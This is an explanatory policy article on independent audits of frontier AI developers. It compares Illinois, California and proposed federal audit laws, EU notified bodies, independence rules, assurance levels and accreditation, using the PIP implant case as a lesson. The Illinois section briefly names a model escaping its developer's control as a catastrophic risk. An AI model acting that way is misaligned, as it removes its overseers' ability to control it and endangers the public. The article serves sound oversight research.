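The published record is also a skewed sample. New York employers can withhold an audit by deciding that the law does not cover them, and the developers in METR's pilot could have left without explanation. If clients are most likely to keep the worst results from being published, researchers who study published assessments will find few harsh ones. They might wrongly blame lenient assessors, or conclude that the systems were better than they were.

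Knowing that an assessor has ties to a developer helps readers decide how far to trust its report, but it cannot show how much those ties affect the assessor's conclusions. To learn that, researchers would need assessors with different ties to examine the same system. OpenAI's embedded evaluations could come close, because METR refuses developers' money and Apollo generally charges a fee. If both examined the same safety claim with the same access, and OpenAI let them publish their conclusions separately, outsiders could begin to compare them.

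## What do the new audit laws and bills require?

Developers of the most capable models have so far admitted outside assessors voluntarily, on terms they negotiated. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest of them to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement on 6 July 2026 as part of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. On 9 September California enacted two laws that regulate assessors but don't require developers to hire them. Under SB 813 the state will designate private assessors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

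The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July 2026, would combine yearly audits with federal licences for IVOs. It was still pending in mid-September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

All these measures let the developer choose its assessor, and none provides for anyone other than the developer to pay for the assessment. They differ more on criteria, supervision and the assessor's liability.

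| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | The client; audits of compliance with state law need a registered auditor, and using an IVO is optional | The developer | The developer, from firms with a licence |
| Who pays? | The developer, with no fee tied to the result | The client; IVOs may not accept a fee tied to the result | The developer, with no fee tied to the result | Not stated, but presumably the developer |
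| Who sets the criteria? | Largely the developer, in its own framework | IVOs propose their methods; a state agency sets the tests for designation | The developer, in its own framework | The IVO proposes its methods and the regulator approves them |
| Who supervises the assessor? | Nobody | The state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | Nobody | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| What liability does the assessor bear? | Ordinary law | Ordinary law, and loss of its designation or registration | Ordinary law | Loss of its licence; immunity over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct |

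### Illinois: auditing a developer's own promises

SB 315's audit rule covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. For example, the model might give expert help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. California and New York already had similar transparency rules, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

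The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and protects unreleased models from theft. The Act lets the developer choose the thresholds. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. In the earlier example, a model helps with 30 per cent of questions about making a pathogen, and the developer's limit is 50 per cent. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test and applied its rule, but need not ask whether the limit should have been 20 per cent.

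NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this requirement "relatively modest" and defends it partly for that reason, since experts still disagree about how to measure safety. It also warns that some developers' existing frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The penalties may encourage more vague commitments, because they make precise ones riskier. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

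The Act's independence rules prohibit the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee from depending on the result. An auditor therefore cannot own shares in the developer or receive a bonus for a clean report. The rules do not cover the auditor's hope of being hired again next year, which was the source of pressure in DeAngelo's theory. The Act does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, require rotation of auditors or expressly ban consulting. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an agreement like PwC's to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise would count.

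Disclosure makes up for some of this. The audit report must name the staff involved, disclose any conflicts of interest they have and describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The copy it sends to the state has the same redactions.

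Auditors gain a legal right to the materials they reasonably need, which most evaluators of advanced models have lacked. But a developer can require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. Some of these precautions are sensible, because a leaked document could help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. They would also make the audit hard to check later. PCAOB inspectors can reopen an audit because the auditor has kept a file of evidence, whereas an Illinois auditor might be able to keep very little.

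No Illinois official is responsible for licensing auditors or inspecting their work. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to get an audit, but the Act's penalties do not apply to auditors. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it leaves other laws in place. A client could still sue a careless auditor under its contract, and an injured outsider could try to persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

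Levi and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This could help a company fix problems early. It would also show the company how strict the auditor is, and the Act does not require it to publish the trial or reveal which auditors it rejected. A developer could therefore try several auditors in 2027 and, in 2028, publish only the report from the one it preferred.

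### California: designation and a register

Legislators rewrote California's SB 813 so heavily that many descriptions of it are out of date. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the attorney general would originally have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have created legal demand for certificates, as bank rules did for credit ratings. A later draft gave the job of designating assessors to a new state commission.

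The version that became law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the legal presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, including for conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but it must not depend on that company for operations or management. It must also report changes in its own funding each year.

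Under SB 813, an applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. Separately, the agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and these groups must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors" and AI safety experts. Requiring competitors makes it harder for one developer to write a standard that favours its own product, but rival developers can still agree that they would all prefer a cheap audit. SB 813 guarantees no seat to consumer, labour or civil society groups, which the agency consults only "as appropriate".

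The agency makes the final decision and must report the working groups' findings to the legislature. Outsiders will be able to read that report, but the law does not require it to identify who proposed what. The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists the bill's source as Fathom, an interested party that promotes this kind of private verification.

AB 1405 is stricter, because from January 2029 it will be illegal to sell certain AI audits in California without registering. It covers audits of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a voluntary test for dangerous capabilities would probably fall outside it. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the most detailed independence rules of any of the American measures:

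- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee does not count by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that built the bias controls for a hiring model could not then audit them.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a material role at the client in the matter under audit.
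- The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way.

Earlier drafts barred an auditor from accepting employment with the client for 12 months after the audit, whereas the final rule's ban ends when the audit does. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the client days later. Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year rule for financial auditors is stricter, at least for top finance jobs. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the 2025 draft also banned every financial interest in the client except the fee, and expressly prohibited knowing misrepresentation in a report. The enacted test covers more kinds of relationship but is more open to interpretation, and the express ban on misrepresentation was dropped. Auditors must still sign a statement that they followed the law.

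California treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own rules, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of CPAs. The institute is a trade association that lost control of public-company auditing standards after Enron. The practical case for this treatment is that accountants already have detailed rules and a state board that can discipline them. But an accounting firm and a start-up bidding for the same audit will have to follow different rules, and the accounting firm's own trade association wrote some of the rules that apply to the firm.

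The agency may investigate a registered auditor when someone reports a violation, and may remove the auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The law does not provide for routine inspections, which had the most encouraging results in financial auditing. Under the law, the audit report goes only to the client, with no general duty to publish it. If the report is too lenient, the client and the auditor may both be content, so complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's staff, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

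### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The federal bill would classify developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. The independence rules for this audit are almost identical to those in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. In the pathogen example, the IVO could object that a threshold of 50 per cent was too high.

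The IVO assesses whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor estimates a model's benefits at $50 billion and the cost of a catastrophe at $1 trillion. On a simple calculation, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent. Nobody has the data to estimate that chance well, so one honest assessor might say 2 per cent and another 8 per cent. A developer choosing between them would have a strong reason to prefer the first, who would pass the model.

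The bill's licensing process is meant to control this discretion. Each applicant would submit a plan describing the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It would also list its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could license the applicant only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Expert panels could advise on the decision, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for all assessments.

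Letting applicants propose their own methods creates an explicit conflict of interest. Applicants know that developers will choose among the licensed IVOs, so they have a commercial reason to propose the least demanding plan that the Under Secretary will accept. Preventing this depends largely on whether the Under Secretary's staff can understand the methods well enough to reject a weak one. The argument for letting applicants propose methods is that a government rule could be obsolete within months, and several competing methods may reveal more than one official test.

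The Under Secretary must also find that an applicant is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry", a wider condition than independence from one client. Read literally, this could exclude any firm that depends on developers' fees, but very large developers would have to hire IVOs and presumably pay them. Only a few companies would be clients. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, says it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The part of the bill on IVOs does not repeat the ban on fees tied to results. It leaves such matters to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write.

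An IVO would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if its methods became obsolete, or if a change compromised its independence. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. This last ground penalises a bad outcome, which independence rules alone cannot do. The IVO could avoid this penalty by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had not carried it out. This would give assessors good reason to report problems, but they might report a great many to make sure they had covered any that later mattered.

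### Reports to the regulator

An IVO would report at least every six months, and the regulator and the developer would receive each report at the same time. The developer could not hide a bad report, as it can under many private contracts, although the bill does not stop an IVO from discussing a draft with its client beforehand. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the original report. If an IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this.

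The IVO would have to judge fixes it had recommended. This is a milder form of self-review than auditing a system the firm built, because the developer decides how to carry out the advice, but an assessor may be slow to admit that its own fix failed. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate the findings, which would provide a second opinion that AI assessments have mostly lacked.

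The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would examine the market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand and how independent they were from the AI industry, and recommend changes. The office is a credible critic because it takes no fees from developers or assessors, but only Congress or the regulator could act on its findings.

### Immunity for licensed assessors

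The FRONTIER Act's most contentious protection shields IVOs from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk materialised from a model that an IVO had assessed, nobody could sue the IVO for the resulting loss under federal or state law, provided it held a licence at the time of the assessment. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion of property would have no claim, even if the IVO's misconduct was deliberate.

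The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the assessor must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. An assessor that gradually convinced itself to trust a valued client would not have committed wilful misconduct, so victims could not hold it liable. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's internal documents until a court had considered whether to dismiss the case.

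In the earlier example, a firm gained £2 million by keeping a client and stood to lose £20 million if outsiders exposed a wrongful pass. Suppose that £12 million of that loss would be damages and £8 million lost business, and that the chance of exposure is 20 per cent. If the firm is liable, its expected loss is £4 million, which outweighs the gain. If it is immune from damages, its expected loss falls to £1.6 million, and a wrongful pass becomes profitable. The threat of losing its licence would then deter the firm only if that loss would cost it more than another £2 million.

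Supporters of immunity can reply that the damages in this example are unrealistic. A catastrophe could cost more than any assessor owns. A small non-profit such as METR could not pay even a tiny share, so the threat of a lawsuit might not make it much more careful, and might stop it from taking the work at all. Liability already worries the Big Four, as EY's Pragasen Morgan made clear, so immunity could bring in more assessors, including large ones. But large firms are the ones that could pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them most, and the bill would remove that threat.

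Under a further immunity clause, an IVO that acts consistently with its obligations and the regulator's rules has not, as a matter of law, committed wilful misconduct. If the Under Secretary approved a plan with weak criteria, the IVO that wrote it could follow it fully, pass a dangerous developer and owe the victims nothing. The bill does not narrow the immunity by excluding gross negligence or by applying it only up to the limit of an insurance policy.

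### Who supported the audits, and who opposed them

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law, which will apply to them. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) quotes Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, who wanted national standards but thought state laws like this one were creating "a de facto nationwide approach". Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said in IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever". Both companies already publish frameworks, so an audit against their own promises would require less of them than an audit against somebody else's standard, though this doesn't show that their stated reasons are insincere.

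The main technology trade groups opposed the audit. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) that there were no recognised certification standards, licences or oversight for AI auditors. Bos (2026), writing for the trade group NetChoice, made the same objection in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, partly in nearly identical sentences, and asked the governor to at least remove the audit requirement. Bos also warned that costs would fall hardest on start-ups, but the audit applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, also opposed the bill, and the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers in general.

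The lack of standards is a serious problem when judging whether a model is safe enough, but matters less when checking whether a company ran the tests it promised. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will speed up the work. Still, the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without specifying who sets them for AI. If no public body does so by 2028, auditors and their clients will set them themselves. The centre suggests that the Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

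Industry had more success in New York, where legislators passed a similar audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiation. CCIA urged Illinois to follow Connecticut and Virginia, which chose a pilot and a study respectively. Under Virginia's law, a state department is to study whether objective metrics exist, whether licensing IVOs is feasible and what supervising them would cost. These questions are worth settling before audits become mandatory, although a study also gives developers another year or two without an audit.

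California's bills met the same objection. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, supported the bill, drawing a comparison with audited financial statements. The software trade group BSA complained that an earlier text of SB 813 had few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs, and wanted legislators to first establish where outside verification was needed. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the result as a "voluntary flexible framework", but it may not stay voluntary in practice. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards later audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

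The FRONTIER Act's bipartisan sponsors want one national standard instead of differing state rules. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, and CBS News reported that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

### Europe's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, have a role mainly in some biometric systems and in products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside check. National authorities designate and monitor these bodies, but the developer can generally choose which one to use. A notified body must be independent of the developer and its competitors, and may not do consultancy that conflicts with its judgement. It must also carry liability insurance unless its government accepts the liability, which is nearly the opposite of the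 immunity in the FRONTIER Act.

Under the AI Act, notified bodies are also expected to take part in European standard-setting, directly or through representatives, or at least to keep up with the relevant standards. EU law therefore encourages assessors to help write the rules they apply.

The Act requires developers to evaluate the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, but it does not require outside evaluators. A voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The European Commission may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so a public body could choose the assessor. The nearest American equivalent is the power in the FRONTIER Act to order an extra assessment, but the bill does not make clear who would choose the firm.

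## Can independence rules and accreditation keep a paid assessor honest?

Even if developers still choose and pay their assessors, governments and professional bodies can limit what an assessor may earn, own or sell, and have someone check its work. Brundage and colleagues combine both approaches in the fullest proposal so far for auditing the most capable AI. They would let developers pay for lighter audits, but want someone else to pay for audits that must support high confidence.

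### What each independence rule removes

Disclosure is the least demanding rule. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and standard, published terms of engagement in place of today's confidential contracts. If the firm that audits the hiring model must disclose that the developer supplies 40 per cent of its income, an insurer can give a favourable report less weight. But the firm still depends on that income, and a rejected job applicant will probably never see the register.

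A ban on fees tied to results stops a client from paying a bonus for a pass, but the assessor can still hope for repeat business, as under the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues accept that such a ban is not enough.

Capping one client's share of revenue makes that hope less powerful. A wrongful pass is profitable when the future profit from the client exceeds the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. If an exposed firm would lose all its clients, and all are equally profitable for their size, this happens whenever the chance of exposure is lower than the client's share of the business. A wrongful pass for a client that supplies half the firm's income is therefore profitable if the chance is below 50 per cent, while a 15 per cent cap lowers that threshold to 15 per cent. The cap is of little use where exposure is very unlikely, and it does nothing about dependence on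 access, such as METR's.

Other professions typically set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues hesitate to copy these figures because so few companies build the most capable models. They suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could also serve other AI companies or sell other services. Large accounting firms and consultancies could diversify most easily, though some also earn money by selling the developers' products.

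A firm that may not sell advice to the companies it audits has no consulting contract to protect and doesn't have to judge systems it helped to build. But it still has the audit fee to protect. The ban is also hard to apply strictly, because an AI audit usually ends with recommendations. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before the results come out, so the auditor may still have to judge whether its own advice worked.

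Cooling-off periods delay moves between auditors and developers in both directions. An auditor who cannot join a client for a year has less reason to please it, and a developer's former employees cannot immediately audit their old colleagues' work. However, an auditor can wait out the year, and friendships and shareholdings may outlast any waiting period.

Rotation limits how many years of fees a firm can expect from a client, and a new firm may find problems the last one missed. It also makes audits more expensive. In the earlier example, a firm's first audit of the hiring model cost £100,000 to carry out and each later one £60,000. If the same firm stays for ten years, the average is £64,000 a year, but if it must leave after two, the average is £80,000. Developers of advanced models would also have to show their secrets to each new firm. Changing only the person in charge of the audit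 is cheaper, and the evidence from financial auditing is more favourable to it.

An assessor could obey all these rules and still apply a lenient standard it had helped to write, or depend on the developer for its evidence. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading the independence of audits of AI agents from 0 to 3, instead of calling an auditor independent or not. An outside firm that the audited company pays gets a 2. To get a 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by someone else and have enforceable rights of access. They also grade the evidence by who could have altered it, and any AI tools used in the audit by whether they share components with the system under audit. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor with no financial ties scores only 1 if it relies on logs that the developer controls.

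### Stricter rules for stronger claims

Brundage and colleagues would vary the rules from audit to audit. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor is and which errors it could not rule out. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | Who does it, and on what terms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the developer's statements | One organisation or a small team, which discloses its conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
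| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the developer's tests | Accredited evaluators with cooling-off periods, several sources of income and disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors whom the developer does not pay; an oversight body can inspect their work | Several million dollars a year |
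| AAL-4, very high | Checks continuously, on the assumption that the company may be trying to deceive | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

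An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The auditor could not rule out deliberate concealment, because it takes the developer's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor could catch a developer that published only its most flattering test results, but would still assume the company was not actively deceiving it. The lightest independence rules therefore apply to the audits in which the auditor trusts the developer most. That is defensible for low-risk systems, where a mistake does less damage and a deeper audit may not be worth its price, but less so for an advanced model whose developer chose AAL-1 because it is cheap.

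The levels also measure only how deep an audit goes, which Brundage and colleagues treat separately from the standard the auditor applies. A thorough AAL-2 audit could establish, with moderate confidence, that a developer had met a very weak standard.

Strict independence rules could exclude many of the people who know enough to audit AI developers. Experts on advanced AI often own shares in the companies that build it, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would forbid the lead auditor to hold shares directly in the audited company, but would let other members of the team take part if they disclosed theirs. A recent employee could join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. For example, a former engineer might explain how to read the developer's training records without deciding whether the developer passes the audit.

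They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, because a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who did all the work. Signing gives the lead auditor a reason to be careful, but not the knowledge to spot a subcontractor's mistake, so the compromise is safest for tasks that someone else can check. They also propose training academic researchers as auditors, which would reduce the need for such exceptions.

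### What accreditation checks

In the UK, a firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, can ask UKAS to accredit it for that work. UKAS examines the firm's procedures, the competence of its staff and how it handles conflicts of interest. It also watches the firm's auditors audit a client. If UKAS is satisfied, it accredits the firm for that specific activity and returns periodically to check that the firm still qualifies.

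UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* names two standards for certifiers. One of them, ISO/IEC 17021-1, covers firms that certify any kind of management system. It treats a certifier's income from its clients as a potential threat to impartiality but permits the arrangement. The certifier must identify the risks from its ownership, finances, staff and contracts, and show how it removes or reduces them. It may not sell management-system consultancy to the clients it certifies or carry out their internal audits. Staff who have advised a client normally have to wait two years before auditing it. The standard sets no fixed limit on one client's share of income and does not require clients to change certifier.

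The other standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, mainly so that their auditors know enough about AI. It also has impartiality rules, but Ghanem and Al-Bander find that these do not cover shared AI tools or evidence that the audited company could have altered.

A certificate for the hiring model itself would come under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which covers the certification of products, processes and services. Under its impartiality clauses, a certifier may not design, make or maintain the product it certifies, or sell consultancy to its client. It must also have a committee or other mechanism to oversee its impartiality, with no single interest dominating. The British government has left AI product certification out of its current plans, so these clauses have had little effect on the UK market.

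UKAS began with a pilot. It says the first seven certifiers included BSI, LRQA and Schellman, and that another 12 organisations were applying. It watched their auditors in the UK, the United States, China and India. In November 2025 BSI announced that it was the first to receive UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025), and by March 2026 it also had Dutch and American accreditation (BSI, 2026). LRQA has since gained UKAS accreditation too. The pilot is over, and UKAS now handles applications routinely. It has also accredited a PECB scheme that certifies individuals as lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, which begins to fill the gap in accredited qualifications that DSIT identified in 2025.

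These certifiers also had a part in designing their own assessment. UKAS invited applicants to help "shape how accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 is applied" to AI management systems. Their experience was useful because nobody had accredited this work in the UK before, but they had an obvious interest in requirements they could meet.

UKAS also charges the firms it accredits, so it has a milder version of the payment conflict. It has many customers and is the UK's only national accreditation body, so it can refuse one of them more easily than a start-up can fail its largest client. A certifier can also approach accreditors abroad, as BSI's three accreditations show.

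The more serious limit is that accreditation takes the underlying standard as given. If a developer meets the looser criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with little work, a competent and impartial certifier should pass the developer, and UKAS would have no reason to object.

### The implants that passed their audits

European law required the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have a qualified outside assessor approve its breast implants. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company with the status of notified body, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that many of the implants contained an unapproved silicone gel, which PIP had been using since October 2002. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

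TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department, where the records showed that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004. Yet PIP made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. It hid its purchases of the unapproved gel but did not falsify the records of the approved one. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence concluded that the mismatch between purchases and production should have led to a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking the supplier would also have exposed it. According to the French courts' summary, Cours d'appel (2021), the ruling was the first by an appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable. The Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), upheld the finding that the firm had breached its duty of vigilance.

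TÜV Rheinland had partly defended itself by citing the professional standards for certifiers, including an earlier edition of ISO/IEC 17021, which it said required only periodic audits and spot checks unless it knew of signs of a problem. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly supported this position in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), which found no general duty to make unannounced visits or to examine devices or business records. But the judgment also required a notified body to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested a problem, and the French courts decided that the missing gel was such evidence. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland stresses that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its job was to check procedures, not to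 test implants.

Victims have waited years for a final answer. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while the German courts that considered the matter before the European ruling all rejected liability. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) found TÜV Rheinland liable for part of the period and awarded patients provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000. Two years later the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of several appeal rulings and sent the remaining questions to a court in Lyon. Such delays make liability a weaker deterrent.

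These rulings concern a lack of vigilance and do not establish that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its business, so the case is weak evidence of the payment conflict. But disclosing the fee or imposing a cooling-off period would not have revealed the missing gel. An assessor also has to check its client's claims against evidence the client cannot easily control, and sometimes has to visit unannounced.

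An AI auditor could compare the computing power a developer has used with the work it has disclosed, much like comparing gel purchases with implants. A large gap might reveal a model that the developer never showed the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call this check "compute accounting". They expect auditors to begin seeing compute records at AAL-2, but reserve regular unannounced inspections for AAL-4.

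The EU tightened its rules after the scandal. Its 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The regulation also lets experts from the European Commission and other countries join national authorities in assessing notified bodies.

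The Commission now wants to revise this regime. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the proposed reform would largely abolish unannounced audits, and TÜV-Verband has since criticised the European Parliament's health committee for accepting fewer independent checks. The association represents German testing firms that sell these audits, so it stands to lose from the reform, but the PIP case supports its argument for keeping them unannounced.

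### Registers, complaints and discipline

Accreditation applies mainly to firms, while professional bodies can discipline individuals. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommended that policymakers prioritize skills frameworks and professional standards. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include AI developers and civil society groups. The paper is part of a series it produced with Resaro, a company that sells AI testing, so at least one assessor was involved in the project.

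The proposals demand more than a voluntary code. Professional associations would vet applicants, publish their ethical standards and keep public lists of members. Overseeing bodies would regularly reassess members' competence, investigate complaints, give whistleblowers a protected way to report, and publish the outcome of disciplinary cases. They could also remove members from the register. Once insurers offer suitable policies, assessors would have to carry professional indemnity insurance. This would give victims of a careless audit some prospect of compensation even if the assessor were a start-up with few assets, and insurers could charge careless firms more.

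Brundage and colleagues want a similar programme, with a basic qualification and specialist endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work under someone else's direction.

Under these measures, an assessor who cheats could face serious consequences, but only if someone notices. Clients will not complain about an undeserved pass, and whistleblowers risk their careers. The most useful proposal may therefore be to give overseers access to client information through members' contracts. Without that access, an investigator might be unable to see the evidence behind a suspicious verdict. The Partnership also recommends peer review, but no large American accounting firm ever failed a peer review, which suggests that assessors should not choose their own reviewers.

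### Repeating the assessor's work

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB in American financial auditing. It would be a non-profit with power to set standards, subject to government approval, inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials. To make it harder to capture, they want it to have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members, which would protect it better than the PCAOB from a single administration. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public studies of audit quality.

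An inspector could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, which would directly increase p, the chance of exposure. The firm in the earlier example stood to gain £2 million from a wrongful pass and lose £20 million if exposed. Suppose the inspector has one audit in five repeated, and the repeats detect 70 per cent of the wrongful passes among them. The chance of exposure is then at least 14 per cent and the expected loss at least £2.8 million, so cheating no longer pays. If each repeat costs as much as an AAL-1 audit, the scheme adds an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of each audit.

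Repeat audits would also show how often competent assessors disagree when given the same evidence. If one firm's verdicts were regularly more lenient than those of the auditors who repeated its work, the overseer would have evidence of bias of a kind that AI assurance has so far lacked. But repeat audits would not reveal whether the standard itself was too lenient.

The second auditor must also be able to notice things the first does not. If two auditors each miss 30 per cent of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9 per cent. If the auditors' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 19.5 per cent by the formula Ghanem and Al-Bander use. Auditors who rely on AI tools built on the same underlying model could easily miss many of the same faults. Adding more of them would not help much, since at a correlation of 0.5 any number of such auditors is worth at most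 two independent ones.

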